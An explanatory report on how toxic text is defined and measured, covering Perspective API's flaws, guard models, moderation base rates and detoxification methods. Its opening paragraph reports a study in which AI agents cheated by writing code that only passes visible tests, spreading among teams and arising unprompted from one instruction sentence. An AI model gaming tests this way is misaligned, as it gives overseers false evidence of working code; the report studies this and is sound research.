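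Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so these rates mainly show how cheating spreads once it has begun. Cheating also began without a planted example in teams that started with an empty record, where 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

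## What counts as toxic text and how it is measured

A test suite, even a faulty one, specifies what a program should do. Nobody has written a comparable specification for toxic text, so for most of the past decade researchers relied on scores from a single free service, Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and which will close on 31 December 2026. Large AI developers now publish results from tests based on their own written policies. These tests measure whether a model's output follows the developer's policy, rather than how toxic Perspective would rate it.

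### Toxicity, hate speech and incivility

*Toxicity*, in Jigsaw's sense, covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments of any kind. *Hate speech* attacks people for a characteristic such as their race or religion. *Incivility*, a term from research on politics, usually means breaking the norms of respectful debate. "Only an idiot would park there" is toxic but not hate speech. "Families of that religion would be happier living somewhere else" uses only polite words, but many readers would call it hate speech. A senator who says that an opponent "has never let a fact get in the way" is arguably uncivil, but a program that searches for rude words would not detect it.

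Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. Some of these papers used the toxicity score to measure hate speech or incivility without mentioning that these differ from toxicity. The score can be a poor substitute. In one test that the review cites, on tweets by members of the US Congress, the score's F1 against human labels for incivility was at most 0.33 out of 1, whatever the cut-off.

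Jigsaw's toxicity score does not quite match its published definition, under which a toxic comment is rude or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions for labelling the training data required only one of these conditions. The model may therefore have learned to score a rude joke as toxic even if it would not make anyone leave.

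### Does toxic text make people leave?

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues describe an experiment relevant to the condition about leaving. They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For a randomly chosen group, the extension also hid toxic text for six weeks. It used Detoxify, an open-source classifier with nearly the same definition of toxicity, and hid 7% of the posts, comments and replies this group would have seen.

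The group that saw less toxic text spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of about 9%, and 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites. If toxic text drove people away, this group should have spent more time on Facebook. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the premise, but it doesn't refute the definition. The overall effect on engagement was small, about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The definition in this experiment also included giving up on sharing one's view, which time on a platform doesn't capture, since somebody may read a quarrel with fascination and decide not to join in. A more serious problem for the definition is that readers react differently, so whether a comment makes people leave depends on the reader as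 well as the text.

The survey also suggests that "toxic" groups together kinds of text that people experience differently. Respondents found a hateful post less entertaining than a similar harmless one, but found a post with swearing more entertaining.

### RealToxicityPrompts

The RealToxicityPrompts collection, from 2020, turned Perspective API's score into a standard test for language models. Gehman and colleagues chose its sentences from web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, 25,000 from each quarter of the scoring scale, which gave about 100,000 openings, or *prompts*. A model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective API scores them all. The test then has two measures:

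- *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest of the 25 scores for a prompt, averaged over all prompts.
- *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

If the highest scores for four prompts are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected maximum toxicity is their average, 0.5. The toxicity probability is 50%, because two of the four scores are at least 0.5.

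For harmless prompts, GPT-3 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.52 and a toxicity probability of 50%. For toxic prompts the figures were 0.75 and 87%. It would be a mistake to conclude that half of GPT-3's continuations of harmless text were toxic, because one bad continuation in 25 is enough to count against a prompt. If each continuation has a 2% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one in 25 is

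1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.40.

A model that produces toxic text in 2% of its continuations can therefore have a toxicity probability of 40%. By the same calculation, GPT-3's toxicity probability of 50% means that about 2.7% of its continuations are toxic, if all harmless prompts are equally likely to produce toxic text.

Some prompts are more likely than others to produce toxic text. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that led all five of their original models to write at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, while some harmless ones ended in a phrase such as "full of". This uneven risk greatly affects the toxicity probability. If a model writes toxic text half the time for 4% of prompts and never for the rest, its average is 2% and its toxicity probability is only 4%, far lower than if every prompt carried a 2% risk. The arithmetic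 is the same as for pass@k, with "toxic" in place of "correct".

HELM, a widely used collection of tests for language models, avoids this problem because its main measure is *toxic fraction*, the share of all continuations that count as toxic. Both imaginary models have a toxic fraction of 2%. The worst-case measures are still useful to a company whose model writes millions of replies a day, since even a rare insult will reach somebody.

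The design also had smaller faults. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, point out that the 20-token limit can cut a harmless word down to "ass", which raises the score. Perspective API was also built for comments written by people. When Gehman and colleagues judged 100 pieces of GPT-2 text, they agreed with the API on 80%, compared with 88% for web documents.

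### What a score of 0.7 means

Gehman and colleagues treated the score as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw calibrated it on a collection in which half the comments were toxic, a far higher share than on most websites.

The chance that a comment with a given score is toxic depends on how common toxic comments are. On the half-toxic collection, about seven in ten comments with a score of 0.7 are toxic, so the odds are 7 to 3. Suppose that on some website only one comment in 100 is toxic, so the odds before scoring are 1 to 99 instead of even. If toxic and harmless comments each receive the same spread of scores in both places, multiplying 7/3 by 1/99 gives odds of about 0.024, or a 2.3% chance that a comment with a score of 0.7 is toxic. The score can still put comments in a sensible order, but a cut-off of 0.5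 or 0.7 doesn't correspond to the same chance of toxicity everywhere.

The score reflects how certain the classifier is that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. As Welbl and colleagues note, a text that scores 0.7 is not necessarily nastier than one that scores 0.5. CRITIC's critiques blur this distinction, since "39% toxicity of insult" sounds like a measure of how insulting the text is.

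Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues instead interpreted Detoxify's score as the share of people who would call the text toxic. They hid anything scoring above 0.3 to remove what three in ten people would object to. This share seems a better target when people dispute what counts as toxic, because it preserves information about their disagreement. Hartmann and colleagues recommend a similar approach for any successor to Perspective API.

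Any such score depends on the information the classifier receives. Perspective API received a short text without details of the speaker, the target or the earlier conversation, so "You absolute muppet" got the same score from an old friend as from a stranger. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which it flagged comments objecting to hateful remarks and missed hatred that takes background knowledge to recognise. It also processed only the first 501 characters, a limit Jigsaw's documentation didn't mention.

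### The same text scored twice

Jigsaw had to retrain its model from time to time because insults change. But it announced only some of the updates and gave researchers no version numbers to cite.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the RealToxicityPrompts collection with the service in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper's text gives it as 49%. Only 232 prompts went from harmless to toxic. The number of full sentences scoring at least 0.75 fell even more sharply, from 25,000 to about 5,200.

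Models' scores changed in the same way. Pozzobon (2023) reports that GPT-3's expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts fell from 0.75 to 0.62 for the same continuations from 2020. Anyone who compared a new model's 2023 score with GPT-3's published one would have thought the new model much less toxic, even if both had written identical text.

HELM had this problem because it added models at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the text of all 37 models, 24 changed places in the ranking by toxic fraction. The toxic fraction changed for only 13 models, but many models had almost the same score, so small changes were enough to reorder them. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd when its toxic fraction went from 0.107 to 0.090. No other model moved more than five places, and the least toxic models hardly moved. Somebody who used HELM to avoid the worst models would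 mostly have made the same choice, but small differences between models ranked next to each other meant very little.

Old scores matter more in research on reducing toxicity, where papers often copy the results of earlier methods instead of rescoring the text. When the same text from one method, UDDIA, was rescored within months of publication, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. Gou and colleagues also took their figures for earlier methods from another paper, so their conclusion that CRITIC does about as well as methods that need special training may rest on scores from different versions of the scoring tool. This probably does not affect their comparison of ChatGPT with and without CRITIC, since they produced both sets of text themselves.

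### Identity, dialect and language

Jigsaw reported early on that its model gave sentences like "I am a gay man" toxicity scores that were too high. It ran a public competition to reduce such errors, but they persisted. Welbl and colleagues trained a language model on web text after removing every document that scored above 0.05. Among the model's continuations that Perspective API still scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

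The filtering also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. At this cut-off, which kept only 22% of the documents, it did about as well as a model a third of its size. Its predictions worsened more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in the English typical of white Americans, and more on text about actresses than on text about actors.

Welbl and colleagues also prompted models with tweets in the two dialects. They scored the continuations with Perspective API and had people rate 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect.

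| Model | Measure | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Toxicity probability (Perspective API) | 72% | 59% |
| Unfiltered | Average human rating, 0 to 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Filtered | Toxicity probability (Perspective API) | 22% | 14% |
| Filtered | Average human rating, 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

They conclude that people, unlike the classifier, found the two dialects' continuations about equally toxic. That may be right, but the table is weaker evidence than it looks. By the same arithmetic as before, a 72% or 59% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 corresponds to about 5% or 3.5% for a single continuation. The human ratings have standard errors of up to four percentage points, so they could not reliably detect a gap that small. The classifier also labelled people's own tweets toxic more often when they were in African American English,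 which is better evidence of bias against the dialect.

Scores also differ between languages. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2025) found that German text scored as more toxic than the same content in other languages. A moderator who applied the same rule to both would act against four times as many tweets in German as in English translation. Scores can be too low as well. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. One word is weak evidence about a whole language, but it shows that a low score can mean the model failed to detect an insult.

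Outsiders can measure these differences but cannot explain them, because Jigsaw did not publish how it chose the comments or who labelled them. The high scores for African American English, for instance, might come from the choice of comments, the labelling instructions or the labellers.

Hartmann and colleagues caution against taking Perspective API's record as evidence that it was worse than its competitors. They note that Jigsaw published model descriptions, training data and its own tests for bias, so critics had far more to work with than they did for closed commercial tools. In tests on real posts, Perspective API detected hate speech poorly, but still better than the models that academic researchers had built.

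### One tool in several roles

Of the 241 papers, 223 used the service in their own research. Of these, 83 compared other systems with it, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 61 to evaluate language models, and 29 to filter training data. When one project combines these roles, the final score cannot reveal the service's own mistakes, a problem Hartmann and colleagues call circular evaluation.

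CRITIC's toxicity experiment used Perspective API both to guide the revisions and to grade the result. The API's scores had also determined which prompts counted as harmless.

The service's errors can improve the experiment's result, whether it scores harmless text too high or toxic text too low. Suppose a model writes "My gay neighbour came round with a cake", and the service wrongly scores this at 0.6. After a critique flags the sentence as toxic, the model deletes "gay" and the score drops to 0.05. This counts as an improvement, although the original was harmless and the revision has lost a fact. If the model instead writes a polite sneer that scores 0.05, the sneer is left unchanged and counts as a success.

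CRITIC may still have made text less toxic, even though its scoring was circular. Welbl and colleagues had people rate the toxicity of model text before and after several treatments to reduce it, and the average human ratings mostly fell along with the automatic scores. But the two agreed less as the treatment became stronger. After the strongest treatments, people judged most continuations scoring above 0.75 to be harmless. CRITIC aimed for scores below 0.1, so at least some of its later revisions probably improved the score more than the text.

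A partial remedy is to use one tool to revise the output and another to grade it. In one method, Welbl and colleagues had the model write up to four continuations and kept the first that a different classifier from Perspective API scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none met that threshold. Perspective API then graded the result. The two classifiers were not fully independent, since the one used for filtering had learned from comments labelled by Jigsaw, so they could easily share mistakes about words like "gay".

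Human ratings are a better check, although people disagree too. In the same study, agreement between raters was about 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Three or more people rated each text, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

### The closure of Perspective API

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will stay active until 31 December 2026 and that users will get no direct help moving to a replacement. It explains that AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen.

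After that date, nobody will be able to follow Pozzobon and colleagues' main advice, to rescore old text before comparing it with new text. To preserve part of the record, Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 collections. Researchers can use these to compare a new classifier with the old one on the same text, but not to score new text. The group has also asked Jigsaw to release the models and the labelling instructions.

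The obvious replacements are other classifiers and language models that apply a written policy, but they may not solve the problem of context. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested such systems on slurs that members of the targeted groups have reclaimed, and found that the systems seldom agreed well with human judgements. The human judges also found these cases hard.

### How developers test for harmful output now

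RealToxicityPrompts suited models that only continued a text. People now mostly give models requests, so developers test whether the response is acceptable under a policy. Toxic language is only a small part of what they test for, which also includes content such as self-harm, violence and sexual material. When developers release a model, they report the results in a *system card*, a document that describes the model's abilities and risks.

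OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test that uses difficult conversations based on real use. The main measure is the *safe completion rate*, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions do not break OpenAI's policies. The test covers the model alone, without the filters that OpenAI adds in its products. Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

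A model could score 100% on such a test by refusing every request, so OpenAI also measures how often models refuse harmless ones. A novelist, for example, has a legitimate reason to ask for a believable argument between two racists. According to OpenAI, Astra is better than its predecessors on both measures. RealToxicityPrompts had no equivalent of the second measure, so a model could have done extremely well by answering every prompt with the same polite sentence.

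OpenAI built the test around conversations that its existing models were handling badly, so the scores do not estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, and comparisons with older models are misleading. Imagine two models that each fail in 1% of conversations, independently of each other. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second about 99%, although they are equally safe. How much this favours Astra depends on which models OpenAI used to choose the conversations, which OpenAI does not specify in the card. But we should expect some improvement on such a test even if the new model is no safer.

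Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also from September, reports a less favourable result. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive subjects, but it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In longer conversations it did about as well as Mythos 5. Its responses to harmful requests improved when Anthropic added the safety instructions it uses on its own website, so a score depends on the instructions as well as the model. Anthropic had reported the same two measures for Claude Opus 5, which kept a high rate of harmless responses with few unnecessary refusals.

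Longer conversations need their own tests because the harm may not be visible in any one message. In OpenAI's tests on self-harm and violence, the user's intention often becomes clear only gradually. A tool like Perspective API would miss most of these cases because it scores one short text at a time. For example, a question about train times is harmless unless the user has just described a wish to die.

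These tests still measure agreement with a company's own policy, and the company usually chooses the cases and the grading method. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test cases change over time, so readers should not compare scores from different system cards. Pozzobon and colleagues found the same problem in HELM, but OpenAI discloses it and retests older models for the comparisons it publishes. Readers also cannot compare OpenAI's rates with Anthropic's, because the two companies use different policies and conversations.

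A shared test could make such comparisons possible. MLCommons, a non-profit, maintains a public benchmark for AI safety called AILuminate. The organisation's working group on AI risk includes people from companies, universities and civil society. Hartmann and colleagues recommend the way MLCommons runs AILuminate, with numbered versions and no single company in charge, though they do not regard it as a replacement for a toxicity classifier. If Perspective API had used version numbers that researchers could cite, HELM's maintainers could have seen which of their 37 models needed rescoring.

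## Checking text with classifiers and guard models

System cards describe how a model behaved in tests. Once the model is in use, developers can also check each text it writes, usually with one of two kinds of tool. A *fixed-category classifier* scores the text for each category on a set list, such as insult or threat. A *guard model* is a language model that checks the text against a written policy and returns a label.

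The difference matters most for text that looks abusive but isn't. Suppose an employee asks a model to draft a complaint, and the draft includes this sentence:

> On 3 May my manager called me a "dirty queer" in front of two customers.

The slur is evidence, and the complaint would be weaker without it.

### Fixed categories

Detoxify, the open-source classifier from the browser-extension experiment, would process the sentence in three steps:

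1. The sentence goes into a small language model that learned from comments labelled for Jigsaw's public competitions.
2. The model returns scores from 0 to 1 for toxicity in general and for narrower categories such as insult, threat and identity attack.
3. The developer's software flags the sentence if a score is above the threshold the developer has chosen.

None of these steps checks why the slur is there. Hanu's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, the documentation for one version, warns that a comment containing swear words or insults will probably be classified as toxic whatever its author's tone or intent.

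OpenAI's *Moderation* describes the company's free classifier, which has 13 categories. It defines harassment as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes" harassing language. The complaint only reports such language, so it should pass under this definition. But the classifier learned from examples and does not apply the definition directly, so it could still flag the complaint. OpenAI warns that even a model's refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content, and advises developers not to block text automatically based on its score. It also plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so developers may have to adjust their thresholds.

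OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives an accuracy score for each category. Each score is roughly the average precision (the share of flags that are right) over all levels of recall (the share of harmful texts caught), so a perfect classifier would score 1. The classifier scored 0.95 for sexual content, 0.83 for harassment, 0.79 for hate and 0.64 for threatening harassment. The score for threatening harassment may be low partly because such threats were rare in the test, since precision falls when fewer texts belong to the category. The tests date from September 2024, although OpenAI published the document in June 2026.

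### A written policy

A guard model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the definition as an input:

1. The developer writes a policy.
2. The software sends the model the policy and the text to check, with earlier messages if they matter.
3. The model reasons about how the policy applies.
4. It returns a label in whatever form the policy requests, such as 0 or 1, perhaps with a rule number and a short reason.

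OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria for what is and isn't allowed, and a few examples close to the boundary. For the complaint, the criteria might be:

> Violation: using a slur against a person or group.
> Allowed: quoting a slur to report, discuss or condemn it.

The correct label is then "allowed". If the developer replaced both lines with "Violation: any text containing a slur", the correct label would be "violation", and the model would not have to change.

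The guide advises against using words like "generally" in a policy, and recommends stating which rule takes precedence in a conflict and when a person should decide. Early tests suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, and that giving the model several policies at once makes it slightly less accurate.

Other guard models come with their own definitions. OpenAI puts Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma in this group, but Hartmann and colleagues describe both as taking their definition from a prompt. Both descriptions could be right, since a model can read its categories from a prompt and still work best with the ones it was trained on. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", between "safe" and "unsafe" because, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), a safe-or-unsafe label does not suit every policy.

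Following a written policy is still hard for these models. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model labelled 46.3% of texts correctly under several policies at once. A text counted only if every label was right, so the figure understates the model's accuracy on individual policies. With five policies and independent mistakes, for instance, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than a guard model working from the policy alone. Such a classifier usually costs less to run, but changing the policy means collecting new labels and retraining it.

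### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a model writes a million outputs and 1,000 of them (0.1%) are toxic. A checker that catches 95% of the toxic outputs and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones will flag 950 toxic outputs and 19,980 harmless ones, so fewer than 5% of its flags are right. Most of its flags are wrong because harmless outputs outnumber toxic ones 999 to 1, not because the checker is especially bad.

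Raising the threshold flags fewer toxic outputs and fewer harmless ones. In the second row of this table, the stricter threshold catches 80% of the toxic outputs and flags 0.2% of the harmless ones. In the third row, a second checker checks only the outputs flagged at the original threshold. It confirms the flag on 90% of the toxic outputs it checks and 5% of the harmless ones.

| Method | Toxic outputs flagged | Toxic outputs missed | Harmless outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
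|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 950 | 50 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| Higher threshold | 800 | 200 | 1,998 | 29% |
| Original threshold, then a second checker | 855 | 145 | 999 | 46% |

OpenAI uses two stages like these, with small classifiers selecting what its slower reasoning model examines. This saves money, but the 46% is probably optimistic, because the harmless texts that reach the second checker are the ones the first wrongly flagged, and many will resemble the complaint.

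### Look-alikes and implicit abuse

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems on short sentences in 11 languages. Some sentences were harmless but resembled hate speech, for example because they quoted a hateful remark to object to it. The rest were *implicit hate*, meaning hateful statements with no slurs, swearing or open insults. The table shows results for two of the guard models, Qwen3Guard 8B and PolyGuard, in five of the languages.

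| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: implicit hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 64% | 4% |
| German | 31% | 16% | 65% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

If the second checker in the earlier example wrongly confirmed 26% of the harmless texts instead of 5%, only 14% of the final flags would be right. The complaint might be wrongly flagged even more often than the average look-alike, since a smaller version of Qwen3Guard flagged about two thirds of the sentences that quoted or mentioned hate in order to oppose it. Also counting "controversial" as a flag would not help, because the same model then flagged 78% to 85% of all the harmless sentences in ten of the languages.

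PolyGuard's many false alarms could mean that its threshold is too low, so Sabadin and colleagues also used a measure that does not depend on the threshold. They measured how often each system scored a random hateful sentence higher than a random harmless one. Random guessing would score 50%. In English, PolyGuard scored 87%, Qwen3Guard 8B 84%, and a conventional toxicity classifier 52%. In Arabic and Hindi, neither guard model exceeded 59%. Native speakers could judge most of the same sentences correctly, with an accuracy of 99% in English, 86% in Arabic and 92% in Hindi.

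The larger Qwen3Guard averaged 81% in the other nine languages, compared with 65% for the smaller one, but it was hardly better in Arabic or Hindi. A developer who looked only at false alarms would miss this problem, because Hindi had the fewest.

These results probably understate what guard models can do, because Sabadin and colleagues tested them outside their main task of judging requests to a chatbot. The study did not include gpt-oss-safeguard, which could have applied a policy with an exception for quotation. All three researchers have ties to a company that detects harmful behaviour, and they disclose an interest in the approach they recommend. But they tested none of the company's products, and they took their sentences from public collections.

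Results also depend heavily on the kind of abuse. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a paper by the makers of a competing system, reports an F1 of about 88 out of 100 for Qwen3Guard 8B in Arabic on a collection of toxic prompts. The same model missed 63% of the implicit hate in Arabic. People can also get abuse past any of these systems by rewording it.

### Policies in other languages

In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), the Qwen3Guard models agreed with human labels on all 50 responses in Korean but on only 70% in Swahili. The human labelers judged Korean translations of the Swahili responses, so some of the disagreement may come from the translation.

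*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could apply policies about African settings. Each test item paired a policy with a conversation that either followed or broke it. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, first with everything in English, then with the conversation in one of ten African languages, and then with the policy in that language too.

| Model | All in English | Conversation translated | Both translated |
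|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 (general-purpose) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard scored low partly because they apply their own fixed categories, while the test measured agreement with other rules. A more informative result is that the 120B version of gpt-oss-safeguard did far worse when the policy was in an African language, as did the general-purpose model it was built from. For now, a Yoruba-speaking moderator may get better results with an English policy, which is a problem if the aim is to let people set rules in their own words.

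The test is limited because language models wrote its policies and conversations and Google Translate translated them. Native speakers of four languages reviewed only 20 samples each, so some of the drop may come from bad translations.

### What can follow a flag

The simplest response to a flag is to block the text. At the original threshold in the million-output example, this would withhold 21 harmless replies for every toxic one. Each is a needless refusal to the person who asked, and the employee would get an apology instead of a complaint letter. Blocking could also remove a polite refusal and the safer alternative it offered, since refusals can trigger flags too. Testing the model alone will not count the needless refusals that a separate filter adds.

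Another option is to have the model write a new reply. Suppose half of a model's replies to some prompt are toxic, and the checker again misses 5% of toxic replies and flags 2% of harmless ones. If the software keeps trying until a reply passes, the share of toxic replies among those that reach the user is

0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 4.9%.

That is a big improvement on 50%. But if every reply to a prompt is toxic, each retry gives the checker another chance to miss one. After 20 attempts, there is a 64% chance that at least one toxic reply has passed, assuming the misses are independent. A limit of two or three attempts avoids most of this risk.

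Rewriting text, as CRITIC does, keeps more of the original than blocking it, but can lose true statements, as FactCorrector's revisions did. For example, a rewritten complaint might read "my manager used unkind language", which leaves out what the manager did. Rewriting may be worse than blocking for text like this, because the user might not notice the change.

A person can read the context and decide, but at one minute each, the 20,930 flags in the example would take about 349 hours, or nearly nine working weeks. It therefore makes sense to send people only the uncertain cases, as OpenAI recommends. Sabadin and colleagues add that the reviewers should speak the language of the text.

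The software's options also depend on when the result arrives. If a reply appears on the screen as the model writes it, OpenAI's moderation scores come only after the reply is complete, so the user may already have read it. One version of Qwen3Guard checks each token as it appears, so the software can stop the reply partway. But it has to classify a slur before it has seen the rest of the sentence.

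### Changing the model instead

Developers can also try to make the model itself less likely to write toxic text. Welbl and colleagues did this by filtering training data. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, instead adjust a finished model while it writes. They work on its *attention heads*, small components that pass information between different parts of a text:

1. They collect pairs of sentences with similar meanings, one toxic and one harmless.
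2. They record each head's output for both sentences.
3. They estimate how far each head is responsible for toxicity, and select those with the highest scores.
4. While the model writes, they shift the output of the selected heads towards the harmless examples.

The score in step 3 is based on the probability that a text would be toxic with some feature present and harmless without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same text, so Wang and colleagues estimate a lower bound from the sentence pairs, using a statistical model to allow for shared influences such as topic. In step 4, a head's output *z* becomes

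*z* + *ασv*,

where *v* is the average difference between the harmless and toxic examples, *σ* measures how much the head's output normally varies in that direction, and *α* is a strength that the developer chooses.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on ParaDetox, a collection of toxic sentences paired with harmless rewrites by people. Detoxify scored toxicity, and GPT-4o-mini rated fluency on a three-point scale.

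| Heads changed | Strength (*α*) | Toxicity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.475 | 1.47 |
| 36 | 5 | 0.364 | 1.37 |
| 72 | 5 | 0.323 | 1.28 |
| 36 | 10 | 0.226 | 0.79 |
| 72 | 10 | 0.011 | 0.45 |

The settings in the last row nearly eliminate toxicity, but the text is barely coherent. Wang and colleagues recommend more moderate settings, where the gains are modest. An existing method that chooses heads by how well they predict toxicity scored 0.379 on this test, close to CausalDetox's 0.364. Across all models and collections, CausalDetox's largest advantage over this method was 0.053.

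Two people also rated 60 outputs from each version without knowing which version had produced them. Average toxicity was 0.240 for the original model, 0.203 for the existing method and 0.184 for CausalDetox. These averages correspond to about 14, 12 and 11 toxic outputs out of 60, so the differences could easily be chance. The ratings are consistent with the automatic scores but too few to confirm them, although Wang and colleagues say they do.

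Implicit abuse is a problem for this approach too. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested DExperts, which uses two helper models to steer the choice of each word. All of its outputs counted as safe on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 98.5% on prompts designed to bring out implicit hate. Changes to training can help. In *IF-GUIDE* (2025), one such method reduced a small model's probability of producing implicitly toxic output from 56% to 23%, while filtering out bad words reduced it only to 46%.

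A model changed to produce less toxic text needs no separate check on every output, but it also produces no flag for a person to review or a user to appeal. If the change made the model avoid the word "queer", the model might leave the quotation out of the employee's draft, and no log would record why. An external checker is easier to inspect and replace, and it works with models whose internals the developer cannot access. Using both seems sensible, because changing the model reduces how much toxic text the checker has to find.

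### Who should write the policy

OpenAI proposes that whoever runs the service should write the policy, since a forum for teenagers and a support group for abuse survivors need different rules. The developer can then revise the policy without retraining a model. Not every developer has the expertise to write one, so OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies. If many services adopt them unchanged, however, one company will again supply the definition.

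Hartmann and colleagues object that a policy prompt merely lets its writer define toxicity, and that people track changes to prompts no better than they tracked changes to older classifiers. They want affected communities to help define toxicity, and they want a record of where those communities disagree. The lack of a standard policy already complicates research. To test gpt-oss-safeguard, *AprielGuard* (2025) had to supply its own policy, so its result depends on that policy as well as the model.

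Abdullahi and colleagues propose giving regions some control over their own rules. Their benchmark draws on questions written by 155 experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers and religious leaders. But GPT-5 turned those questions into rules, so the experts chose the subjects without writing the policy. For the policy to be fully local, local people would need to write the rules or at least approve them.

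Sabadin and colleagues propose defining harm by what a message does, such as threatening or isolating someone, because these acts exist in every language while slurs vary. This would help with the complaint, which only reports an insult. The researchers accept that somebody must still decide what counts as each act, and this can be hard. In their own data, native French speakers marked 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences as hateful. Involving more French speakers in writing the policy would expose that disagreement, but someone would still have to choose a rule.

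## What happens when the checker is wrong

A checker can misapply a rule even when everyone agrees on it. The damage from its mistakes depends on how often the model is right, how many attempts the model gets, and what the software does with rejected outputs. The same calculation applies to invented citations, faulty programs and abusive remarks, provided that people agree which outputs are good.

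### What an acceptance is worth

Let *p* be the share of a model's outputs that are right. Let *a* be the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong outputs that the checker passes) and *b* the false rejection rate (the share of right outputs that it fails). The checker then passes *p*(1 − *b*) right outputs and (1 − *p*)*a* wrong ones, so an accepted output is right with probability

*p*(1 − *b*) / (*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*).

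Suppose that *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1, and that the checker judges 1,000 outputs from each of two models.

| Model's accuracy (*p*) | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Accepted outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 630 of 700 | 60 of 300 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 180 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 53% |

The checker is equally good in both rows, but an output it approves is much more likely to be wrong if it comes from the weaker model. A developer who tries out a checker on easy questions will therefore trust it too much on hard ones. When errors are rare, the same effect makes a checker's approval more reliable. In the earlier example of a million outputs, only 50 of the 979,070 that the toxicity checker passed were toxic, because so few were toxic to begin with.

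In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call the difference between the last column and *p* the *verifier gain*. It is 21 points for the first model and 33 for the second. They recommend using verifier gain instead of the checker's accuracy, which can be misleading. If a model is right 95% of the time, a checker that accepts everything is 95% accurate even though it catches no errors.

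### Drawing again until something passes

*Resampling* means having the model write new outputs until the checker accepts one, as in the example of the toxic replies. With the weaker model, each attempt has an 18% chance of producing a right answer that the checker accepts, a 16% chance of producing a wrong answer that it accepts, and a 66% chance of being rejected. Each rejection leads to another attempt with the same chances, so however many attempts it takes, the accepted answer still has a 53% chance (18/34) of being right.

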